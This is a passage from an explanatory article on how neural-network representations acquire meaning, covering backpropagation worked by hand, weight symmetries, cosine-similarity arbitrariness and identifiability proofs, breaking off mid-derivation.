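# How learned features get their meaning: labels, backpropagation and the loss function

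## What a learned representation is and how training changes it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. The connections between units have adjustable numbers called weights, which determine what the function computes. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of that input. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, and the representations change along with the weights. The lists can be long. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, a popular account, gives 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

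People interpret these numbers as if they stood for something. A researcher who finds a number that rises when a film review is favourable may call it the sentiment unit, and an engineer may treat two documents with similar lists of numbers as being about the same subject. These interpretations often work, but it is less clear what justifies them. The meaning might come from the data, people's labels for the data, the formula that scores the network's mistakes, the network's design, its random starting weights, or the person interpreting the numbers. Working through the arithmetic of training, which is short enough to do by hand, settles part of this question.

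### The parts of a network

An input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its activation. The units in the example below use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of units that process the same numbers in parallel, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The later weights that turn a hidden representation into an output are called its readout.

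*From Horner's rule to neural networks* (Pareschi, 2026) compares neural networks with ordinary curve fitting in detail. Someone who fits a polynomial chooses the building blocks in advance (x, x², x³ and so on), and the data determine only how much of each to use. A neural network also ends in a weighted sum of building blocks, but training changes the blocks as well as the amounts.

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) uses the exclusive-or problem to show why hidden layers are useful. The network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Without hidden units, a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) have nothing in common and need the same output. Adding one hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are 1 makes the problem solvable, because it changes which inputs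 resemble each other. Much of what hidden layers do is rearrange inputs in this way, so that the readout can map them to the right outputs more easily.

### Axes, directions and geometry

A layer with n units represents an input as a point in n-dimensional space. Three things in that space can seem to carry meaning, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

An axis is one coordinate of the space, the activation of a single unit. An embedding is a representation stored or compared as a vector, such as a word vector. Google's *Embeddings*, a page from a machine-learning course, places foods on a plane whose axes are named "sandwichness" and "dessertness", with apple strudel at (0.5, 0.3) and hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). The diagram is a teaching aid, and the axes a model learns do not come with names.

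A direction is any line through the space, usually a weighted mix of many units' axes. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) explains how linguists can build a direction for danger by marking its two ends with seed words, such as "dangerous" and "unsafe" at one end and "safe" and "harmless" at the other. Any other word's position along the line then serves as its danger score.

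The geometry is the set of distances and angles between the representations of different inputs. Rotating the whole space changes every coordinate but leaves the geometry the same. According to course notes from MIT's *Representation Learning*, a good geometry places two photographs of golden retrievers close together even when their pixels differ greatly.

Many researchers assume that a network encodes each feature, meaning each property of the input that it has come to register, as a direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the assumption as a formula. A layer's activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present in the input:

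h(x) = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + f₃(x)·v₃ + …

The sum may contain more features than the layer has units, an arrangement called superposition. The feature vectors then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap, and a single unit responds to several unrelated features.

Three tools recur in the evidence. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a frozen representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains information about that property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope these directions will be easier to interpret than the original units. A similarity matrix is a table with one row and one column per input, where each entry measures how similar two inputs' representations are. Researchers use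 it to compare networks with each other or with brains. It preserves the geometry of the representations but not their axes, so it can't show whether a single axis means anything.

### Targets, with and without human labels

Training a network requires a target, which is the output the network should have given for a particular input. The loss function is the formula that measures how far the actual output was from the target. In the classic case, a person supplies the target as a label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat.

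Language models mostly learn from text that nobody has labelled, but their training is still supervised because the text itself supplies the targets. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After "The quick brown fox" the target is "jumps", and after "jumps" it is "over". The network assigns a probability to each of some 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability of the one that came next. The same paper notes that supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or choose the example texts, is the same operation on different text. Training without annotators is usually called self-supervised learning, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines by its use of supervision signals that come from the data itself.

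"No labels" therefore means that no person annotated the text. Every position in the text still has a right answer, and the model makes an error whenever it gives that answer a probability below 1.

Category labels and text tokens differ in how much they can teach a network. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) measures how easy a feature is to learn by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, and notes that the total reduction across all features cannot exceed the information in the labels. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15, and a page of text contains hundreds of tokens. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs gets at most one bit per picture, so training does little to make it represent anything else about the scene.

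### One step of backpropagation

Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues described it in their 1985 report and credited Parker and Le Cun with similar methods. The derivation for one hidden layer takes a few lines.

Let the input be x. Hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, forms the sum zⱼ = wⱼ·x, and has activation hⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). The readout multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight aⱼ and adds the results, so the output is y = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … . With target t, the squared loss is L = ½(y − t)². To find how the loss responds to the incoming weights of unit j, follow the chain of effects backwards from the loss:

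- The loss changes with the output at the rate y − t, the output error.
- The output changes with the unit's activation at the rate aⱼ, the outgoing weight.
- The activation changes with the sum zⱼ at the rate 1 if the unit is on, and 0 if it is off.
- The sum changes with the incoming weights at the rate x, the input itself.

The chain rule of calculus multiplies these together. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small way downhill, by a fraction η known as the learning rate:

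change in wⱼ = −η · (y − t) · aⱼ · x   (if the unit is on; otherwise no change)

Each update adds a multiple of the input vector to a unit's incoming weights. This multiple can be positive or negative, and it depends on the output error times the unit's outgoing weight aⱼ. The outgoing weight changes by −η · (y − t) · hⱼ. If the network has several outputs, the error at each output is multiplied by the weight connecting the hidden unit to it, and the sum of these products determines the change in the unit's incoming weights.

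For example, suppose the input is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1. Two ReLU units have incoming weights (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Their activations are 0.5 and 1, so the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the target is 1, the output error is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the first unit's incoming weights change by −0.1 × (−1.5) × 1 × (1, 2) = (0.15, 0.3). The second unit has the opposite outgoing weight, so its incoming weights change by (−0.15, −0.3). If the target is −2 instead, the error is +1.5 and both weight changes reverse sign.

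| | Before the step | After it, target 1 | After it, target −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, incoming weights | (0.5, 0) | (0.65, 0.3) | (0.35, −0.3) |
| Unit 2, incoming weights | (0, 0.5) | (−0.15, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.8) |
| Outgoing weights | 1 and −1 | 1.075 and −0.85 | 0.925 and −1.15 |
| Representation of the input (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (1.25, 0.25) | (0, 1.75) |
| Output | −0.5 | 1.13 | −2.01 |

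The fourth row shows that, with the same input and starting weights, a single training step produces two quite different representations of that input, depending only on the target. After a step with target 1, the first unit activates strongly and the second hardly at all, while after a step with target −2, the first unit no longer activates.

### What the data, the target and the starting weights each contribute

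Every change to the incoming weights in the table is a multiple of (1, 2). That direction comes from the input, and no choice of target could have moved the weights along any other line. For the first unit, twice the first weight minus the second weight equals 1 both before and after the step, whichever target applied. This combination corresponds to a direction at right angles to the input, so training on this input never changes its starting value.

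The target and the loss function determine the sign and size of the error term, and so of the step. If the target had been 0, both the error and the step would have been a third as large. If the loss had been the plain distance between output and target, not its square, the error term would have been −1 or +1 however far off the output was, and with the target of 1 the first unit would have moved by (0.1, 0.2). Pareschi therefore treats the loss as a modelling choice rather than a technical detail. The usual loss for next-word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Each token's error term is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that token was correct. If a model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.2 and "sleeps" 0.3, and "jumps" is correct, the errors are −0.8 and +0.3, and backpropagation carries both back through the readout to every hidden unit.

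With more than one training example, the roles of the inputs and the errors are harder to separate. The total change to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of many inputs, and the errors determine how much each input counts. Because the errors depend on the targets, the targets help determine the direction of the total change, within the range of directions the inputs allow. In a deeper layer, the input is the previous layer's representation, which training is changing at the same time.

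The random draw of starting weights determines which unit takes which role. The first unit moved towards the input under target 1 because its outgoing weight started out positive. If we swap the two units' starting weights, both incoming and outgoing, the network gives exactly the same outputs before training and after every step, but the first axis now does what the second did, and vice versa. Nothing in the data, the target or the loss favours either arrangement.

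The starting weights also have to be drawn at random because units that start with identical weights stay identical. Suppose both units start with incoming weights (0.5, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and the target is 2. Each activation is 0.5, the output is 1 and the error is −1. After one step, both units have incoming weights (0.6, 0.2) and outgoing weight 1.05. The units are still identical, so every later step will also change them equally, and the pair will always behave like one unit with a doubled outgoing weight. Rumelhart and colleagues described this problem in 1985, noting that a network that starts with equal weights can never learn a task that needs unequal ones. They solved it by starting from small random weights.

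Another of their experiments shows how much can depend on the draw. They trained a network to copy eight input patterns to its output through only three hidden units, so it had to find a compact code. The third pattern became (1, 1, 0), the fourth became (1, 1, 1), and the first became (0.5, 0, 0), with one unit half on, which nobody had planned. The task requires only that the readout can tell the eight codes apart, so the third pattern could just as well have had the fourth's code.

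### What "this axis means X" can claim

A year later, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a more suggestive case in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. The input and output encodings had a separate unit for each person and contained nothing about nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered the remaining four correctly. Of the six hidden units that encoded the given person, one mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

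Suppose someone now says that the second of these units means generation. They could be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the axis carries information about generation, meaning that its activation varies with the person's generation, so an observer could predict one from the other. This standard is easy to meet. In *Use and usability*, a survey of how several disciplines talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The standard also doesn't single out one meaning, because an activation that correlates with generation will correlate with other things too.

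A stronger claim is that the network uses the axis for generation, so that altering the activation would alter the answers as a change of generation should. As Baker and colleagues stress, a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form without affecting anything downstream, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Testing for use requires an intervention in which researchers remove or change the activation and observe the output.

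The third claim is that the axis matches a human concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He also discusses a well-known failure that shows why this claim needs its own evidence. A classifier can learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A unit that responds to snow in such a network would carry information about whether the animal is a wolf, and the network would use it to answer "wolf". A researcher who checked only those two things might well mistake it for a wolf unit. Other units may be informative and useful but track a mixture that no language has a word for.

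The 1986 paper bases its interpretation of the family-tree network on the pattern of weights. Training shrank every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stayed large only if it helped to reduce the error. Large weights are therefore some evidence that the network uses the information as well as carrying it. The match with the human concept of a generation is the researchers' own interpretation. It is persuasive because the task was about kinship and the network generalised, but they report no test in which they altered the unit and checked whether the answers shifted by a generation. Philosophical theories of content usually also require that a state be able to misrepresent, a condition that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds to information and use.

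### Two views of where the meaning comes from

On one view, training gives learned features their meaning. The targets determine what matters, backpropagation carries that information to every weight, and each unit becomes a detector for something the task requires. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) builds a version of this view into its definition of a representation as a function that locally solves an optimisation problem. Freiesleben describes a stronger version, which he found widespread among machine-learning researchers but does not accept. It holds that networks that do human tasks must have acquired human concepts, and that they keep those concepts in identifiable parts, perhaps in single units.

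The opposing view holds that training constrains the outputs and leaves the coordinates arbitrary. The network can use any internal code that the readout can decode, so a single axis has no meaning until someone assigns it one. Quanta Magazine makes a strong version of this claim about word embeddings, calling their coordinates "meaningless, except for how close they happen to be to other known points." People who hold this view can still think that representations have content, but they locate it in the geometry or in directions that researchers have to look for.

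The two-unit network's representation changed when the target changed, which is consistent with the first view, and its units could swap places without affecting the output, which is consistent with the second. If swapping were the only freedom, a network retrained from new random weights would contain the same detectors in a different order, and single units would be well worth naming. But training may also leave the axes free to rotate. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in that case, reading a single unit would reveal no more than reading a random direction.

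## Proofs of what correct predictions leave undetermined

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same prediction loss, however different their hidden representations are, so more training data cannot favour one over the other. The proofs below show which representations can produce the same outputs, and so how much correct predictions leave undetermined. Which of these representations a training run reaches also depends on the starting weights, any penalty in the loss and how gradient descent updates the weights.

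### Rotating and rescaling a representation

Suppose a layer represents an input as (3, 4) and the readout weights are (2, 1). The output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating the plane so that (3, 4) lands on the first axis sends any point (p, q) to ((3p + 4q)/5, (3q − 4p)/5), so the representation becomes (5, 0). The same rotation turns the readout weights into (2, −1), and the output is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10.

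Other inputs keep their outputs as well. An input at (1, 2) has an output of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The rotation moves it to (2.2, 0.4), and 2.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 is again 4. Its distance from the input that started at (3, 4) also stays at about 2.83. Only the individual activations change. For the input that started at (3, 4), the second unit's activation falls from 4, the higher of the two, to 0.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations of a layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, where the representation has 896 axes. Compared axis by axis, the rotated and unrotated activations had a squared difference of up to about 700,000. Under CKA, a standard score for comparing geometries, the two were identical for every rotation.

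Rescaling a single axis also changes the geometry. Suppose two inputs have representations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the readout weights are (3, 1). The outputs are 4 and 2. The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0. Tripling the first axis and dividing its readout weight by three changes the representations to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the readout weights to (1, 1). The outputs are still 4 and 2, but the cosine similarity is now (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.8. Shrinking the axis to a third of its original size would give −0.8, and factors between a third and three give the values in between.

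Both changes follow one rule. If M is any linear map that has an inverse, then

readout · representation = (readout · M⁻¹) · (M · representation)

so the readout can undo whatever M does. Under suitable conditions the targets do fix a representation up to a linear map of this kind, but the cosine example shows how much such a map can alter.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Engineers often use cosine similarity to decide which items are alike. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied the practice in a simple kind of recommender system. The system gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Training adjusts these inner products and doesn't use the cosine between items.

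Whether that cosine has a definite value depends on the penalty that keeps the model's numbers small. One common penalty applies to the product of the two matrices that hold the learned vectors. Stretching an axis of the item vectors and shrinking the matching axis of the user vectors doesn't change this product, so the penalty stays the same. For a model with as many axes as items, Steck and colleagues derive an optimal solution in which every pair of different items has cosine 0, so that no item resembles any other. Another solution makes exactly the same predictions but gives quite different similarities.

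The other common penalty applies to the user and item matrices separately, much as weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights in a neural network. Stretching one matrix then increases the penalty by more than shrinking the other reduces it, so the solution is unique up to rotation. The resulting cosines may still measure similarity poorly, and the paper leaves that question open. It also cites experiments in which the penalty on the product, which leaves cosines arbitrary, gave better predictions on new data.

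Steck and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. They trained models with 50 axes, and three moderate rescalings of the same solution differed greatly in which items appeared to belong together.

Word embeddings have the same problem. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) considers methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn one matrix of word vectors and another of context vectors. Their loss functions depend only on the product of the two matrices, so applying any invertible linear map to the word vectors leaves the loss unchanged if the context vectors are adjusted by its inverse. But the usual tests of word embeddings compare words by cosine similarity, and only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave every cosine unchanged.

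An invertible map in d dimensions has d² adjustable numbers. Rotations, which preserve cosines, account for d(d − 1)/2 of them, and uniform scaling, which also preserves cosines, accounts for one more. The remaining d(d + 1)/2 − 1 can change the cosines without changing the loss. With 300 axes, that is 45,149 numbers. Carrington and colleagues conclude that one embedding may beat another on word tasks largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. They also show that a popular way of tuning embeddings, raising the scale of each axis to an adjustable power, searches only a single curve through the set of these solutions.

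Carrington and colleagues prove that if the axes of the word vectors must have unit length and be perpendicular to each other, measured across the vocabulary, the only remaining freedom is to rotate the vectors. Further conditions on the context vectors remove that freedom too. They add that the resulting solution is mathematically natural but need not be the best one for word tasks.

In a short reply to Steck and colleagues, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) favours a different constraint, scaling every vector to length 1 during training. Stretching an axis would then usually break the constraint. The scaling has to happen during training, because scaling (3, 1) and (3, −1) to length 1 afterwards leaves their cosine at 0.8. *Semantics at an Angle* (2025) reports that OpenAI's and Google's embedding models returned unit-length vectors as of April 2025, but the length of a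 finished vector doesn't show what the training loss constrained.

Bouhsine's proof skips a case in which rescaling the axes changes the cosine between two vectors but keeps both at length 1. The unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have cosine 0. Multiplying the first axis by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have cosine 0.5. With only these two items, requiring length 1 would not fix the cosine. The argument works once there are items in enough different directions, because no rescaling can then keep all of them at length 1. Most real collections of items should meet that condition.

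### Why a ReLU layer allows fewer changes

The readout can undo M only if nothing nonlinear happens in between. In a ReLU layer, M would have to act on each unit's sum before the function sets negative values to zero, and zeroing them may remove the information the readout needs to undo M.

The earlier rotation shows how this fails. Suppose an input gives two ReLU units the sums 3 and −4. Their activations are (3, 0), and with readout weights (2, 1) the output is 6. Rotating the sums first gives −1.4 and −4.8, so both activations are 0. No readout weights can then produce 6 without a separate constant, which would also change the outputs for other inputs. The rotation worked for the sums 3 and 4 because neither rotated sum was negative.

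Two kinds of change do pass through a ReLU. Swapping units is harmless, and so is multiplying a unit's sum by a positive number, because ReLU(3z) is always 3 × ReLU(z). A negative multiplier fails, since it turns the unit on for exactly the inputs that used to turn it off. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that swaps and positive rescalings are the only invertible linear maps that can pass through a ReLU layer in this way. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the corresponding results for other components:

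| Component | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible linear map, including rotations |
| ReLU layer | Swapping units; multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number |
| Tanh layer (an S-shaped function in place of ReLU) | Swapping units; reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights |
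| Queries and keys in a transformer (vectors whose inner products determine how much one token draws on another) | Any invertible linear map of the queries, with a compensating map of the keys |
| Softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) | Adding the same amount to every score |

Axes can therefore be free in one part of a network and constrained in another. Han notes that the vectors passed between a transformer's layers can rotate freely only if every later component can absorb the rotation. Normalisation steps with a separate learned multiplier for each axis prevent this, although one can often multiply those multipliers into the next weights before rotating.

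Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on small image classifiers. They transformed the sums going into one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Random swaps and positive rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did, as expected from the proof.

They also joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another that had started from different random weights. When only swaps and rescalings were allowed at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers, but a general linear map did clearly better. Independently trained networks are therefore not just reordered copies of each other, even where the layer itself rules out rotation. The ReLU proof also doesn't establish whether a network puts meaningful features on its axes, which has to be measured.

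### How far the geometry can change

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that a network's outputs guarantee little about the geometry of its hidden representation, where one might look for meaning after giving up on single axes. They studied networks with two linear layers, in which one weight matrix turns the input into a hidden representation and a second turns that into the output. For a wide enough hidden layer, they derived a formula for every pair of matrices that achieves the lowest possible error on the training data.

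The formula divides input space into three parts: directions that matter for the targets, directions that occur in the data but don't matter, and directions that never occur. The hidden layer has to keep the relevant directions distinguishable, but it can stretch and mix them. It can also carry irrelevant ones, provided the second matrix cancels their effect on the output. This leaves the hidden geometry almost free. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. They picked a solution in which the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. The outputs were still correct, and the similarity matrix was highly structured, but its structure had nothing to do with the hierarchy.

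They did something similar with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They adjusted the trained network's weights until the representations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Keeping the predicted digits the same is a looser condition than keeping the exact outputs, but they also produced an uninformative similarity matrix using only changes that preserved the outputs exactly.

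Conversely, two networks can have nearly the same geometry but behave differently because their readouts differ. Han damaged language models, then restored their hidden representations until they matched the originals with a CKA of about 0.99. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the originals'. Training a damaged model to match the original's outputs brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, although its representations were no better aligned than before.

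### Adding, duplicating and scaling units

ReLU networks don't have the full freedom of linear ones, so it might seem that their geometry should be more secure. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that spare units bring much of the freedom back. They consider networks with one hidden layer and require the output to stay the same for every possible input, including inputs outside the training data. By a feature they mean one unit's list of activations across a set of inputs. The known ways of changing the weights without changing the function, they prove, affect these features through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

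- Addition puts in new units that have no net effect on the output, for instance because their outgoing weights are zero.
- Duplication copies a unit and divides its outgoing weight among the copies.
- Scaling multiplies a unit's activations by some number, and its outgoing weights compensate.

If similarity is the inner product of two representations, each entry in the similarity matrix is the sum of the units' contributions, where a unit's contribution is its activation for one input times its activation for the other. The matrix can therefore be split into an essential part, from features that the function requires in some form, and an auxiliary part, from everything else. Duplicating a unit doubles its contribution, and tripling its activations multiplies the contribution by nine. In a ReLU network, scaling can give each feature's contribution any positive weight.

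The exclusive-or problem makes this concrete. Theiss and colleagues coded the two inputs as −1 or 1 and trained networks with two ReLU units to tell whether the inputs differed. Here are two of the solutions that gradient descent found, rescaled to give whole numbers:

- The difference network has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2), and its output is 2h₁ − h₂ + 1.
- The sum network has hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂ − 1.

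On the training data, both networks output 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. They still compute different functions, because at (0, 0), which is not in the training data, the difference network outputs −1 and the sum network outputs 1.

Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero does not change the function that the difference network computes. Here the added unit has activation 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), three times that of a unit in the sum network. The table gives the inner products between the hidden representations of each pair of inputs.

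| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with the idle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |

Researchers commonly compare two similarity matrices by the correlation between their entries. The matrices of the original difference network and the enlarged one have a correlation of 0.08, even though both networks compute the same function. The enlarged network's matrix has a correlation of 0.99 with that of the sum network, which computes a different function. Someone who used these correlations to infer which two networks compute the same function would therefore choose the wrong pair.

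Wider networks have room for more idle units. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations between a network's similarity matrix and any fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. For high-dimensional inputs such as images, this limiting range typically runs from almost −1 to almost 1. To reach the limit with P test inputs, a network needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network, or 4,949 more for 100 images. The reference matrix could come from brain recordings, so the correlation between a wide enough network's similarity matrix and a brain's could be almost 1 or almost −1 without any change in what the network computes.

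### An extra coordinate that the readout ignores

Idle units can also change what information a representation contains. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) turns this into a general test for claims about representations. A network is treated as a representation h followed by a readout c, so its prediction for an input x is c(h(x)). A fiber is the set of all pairs of h and c, within the class of networks under consideration, that make the same predictions. The predictions determine a property of the representation if and only if that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

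If two pairs make the same predictions but only one has the property, the predictions aren't enough to determine whether the pair that produced them has it. If all pairs that make the same predictions agree on the property, one can assign it to the predictions themselves, regardless of which pair produced them.

To show that a property fails the test, it is enough to find two pairs that disagree, and Sevetlidis gives a general way to construct them. Take any statistic q(x) of the input, append it to the representation as an extra coordinate, and let the readout ignore it:

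new representation = (h(x), q(x)),   new readout(u, v) = c(u)

In the earlier example, (3, 4) might become (3, 4, 1), where the final 1 records that a photograph was taken outdoors. With readout weights (2, 1, 0), the output is still 10. A probe can now perfectly recover whether the photograph was taken outdoors, although the network does not use that information. So we cannot tell from the predictions alone that a representation has discarded the background, that it is compact, or that it stays the same when someone flips the image.

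Sevetlidis illustrates the construction with real classifiers. In OfficeHome, a collection of object images in several visual styles, a probe identified the style from the original representation with 66.7% accuracy. After he appended the style label as an extra coordinate, the probe's accuracy rose to 100%, and every prediction of the classifier stayed the same. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the experiment does not show whether training would produce such a coordinate on its own.

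His second experiment comes closer to that question. He trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then used probes to identify the background as land or water. After ordinary training, the classifiers had a test accuracy of 87.7%, and the probes identified the background with 88.7% accuracy. Classifiers that passed information through a narrow bottleneck did slightly better on the birds, at 88.3%, while the probes' accuracy on the background fell to 82.1%. Classifiers that perform similarly on the task can therefore contain different amounts of information about the background. But the background in this dataset is a useful clue to the bird, so the classifiers may have used that information. They had also already learned from a large general image collection, so the information may not have come from the bird labels.

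The criterion always depends on which networks are being considered. Suppose the readout never gives two different representations the same output. Then if flipping an image leaves the output unchanged, it must also leave the representation unchanged, so the predictions determine whether the representation changes under flipping. Sevetlidis lists other ways to get an answer: restricting the architecture, adding a rule that selects one network from each fiber, or measuring the representation directly.

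### Whether training supplies the missing constraint

How much these results matter depends on how training selects among the networks with the right outputs. If training always led to the same geometry, the elephants would be mathematically possible but irrelevant in practice. The most studied selection rule is a preference for small numbers.

A unit with activation 2 and outgoing weight 2 contributes 4 to the output, and so does a unit with activation 4 and outgoing weight 1. The squares add up to 8 for the balanced unit and 17 for the unbalanced one, so minimising the sum of squares fixes the scale. It also eliminates idle units, which add to the sum without contributing to the output.

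For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that minimising the squared weights leaves only one possible similarity matrix, which the training data determine. Minimising the squared hidden activations plus the squared readout weights also leaves only one, though generally a different one. In the hierarchy task, minimising activations and readout weights gave a similarity matrix that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weights gave one that mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. Neither minimisation determines the axes, because a rotation doesn't change a sum of squares.

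Theiss and colleagues obtain a similar result for ReLU networks. Under certain conditions, the versions of a network with the smallest weights all have the same similarity matrix, however wide they are. The auxiliary part disappears, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. All the exclusive-or solutions that Theiss and colleagues found meet these conditions. Choosing the smallest weights would, for example, remove the idle unit from the enlarged difference network.

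A need to withstand some kinds of noise could favour the same kind of solution. Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks, neither noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data constrains the hidden geometry enough, but noise in the weights does. Input noise fails because its effect depends only on the network's overall function. With weight noise, an error in an outgoing weight matters more when the unit's activation is large, and an error in an incoming weight matters more when the outgoing weight is large, so the most robust network has small activations and small outgoing weights. Among their digit classifiers, those with rescaled or idle units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals did. Those with duplicated units held up better, because independent errors in the copies partly averaged out.

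Ordinary training sometimes supplies part of this pressure. Without a penalty on their size, the weights stop changing once the output error reaches zero, and any idle unit stays as it is. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after that point. If it shrinks them by 1% per step, an idle unit's incoming weights fall below 1% of their original size within 500 steps.

The size of the starting weights also matters. For a ReLU unit trained in very small steps without weight decay, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant, because backpropagation changes both sums at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues discuss how such conserved quantities arise from changes to the weights that leave the output the same. A unit that starts with small weights therefore stays close to balanced, while a badly unbalanced one stays that way. This is consistent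 with the results of Braun and colleagues, whose digit classifiers started from small weights and ended up with similarity matrices that reflected the digit classes. But their proofs don't assume any particular learning algorithm, and they don't show how training would reach a given solution.

Even a strict preference for small weights may not settle the geometry, because it chooses among networks that compute the same function, and the training data may allow several functions. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 exclusive-or networks from different random weights, and 296 reached their target loss. Of these, 140 used the difference of the inputs and 156 used the sum. The most common solution of each type, again rescaled to whole numbers, was:

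- ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which 83 networks found
- 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which 88 networks found

The weights in these two solutions have the same sizes, so a preference for small weights would not favor either one. The solution based on the difference gives the matching inputs, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the same hidden representation and keeps the two differing inputs apart. The solution based on the sum does the opposite. Every run used the same four examples, labels and loss function, so only the random starting weights can explain which solution a network reached.

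## Proofs of what the targets do determine

Correct predictions determine some properties of a representation but leave much open. In language models and most classifiers, if two networks assign the same probability to every label for every input, their last-layer representations are linear maps of each other, provided there are enough labels. The proof also shows how many dimensions of the representation a set of labels can determine.

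### From equal probabilities to a linear map

The result comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They consider networks that give an input x the last-layer representation f(x) and give each label y a vector of readout weights g(y). The probability of a label is proportional to the exponential of an inner product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

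Choose one label r as a reference. Dividing the probability of y by the probability of r cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking the logarithm leaves

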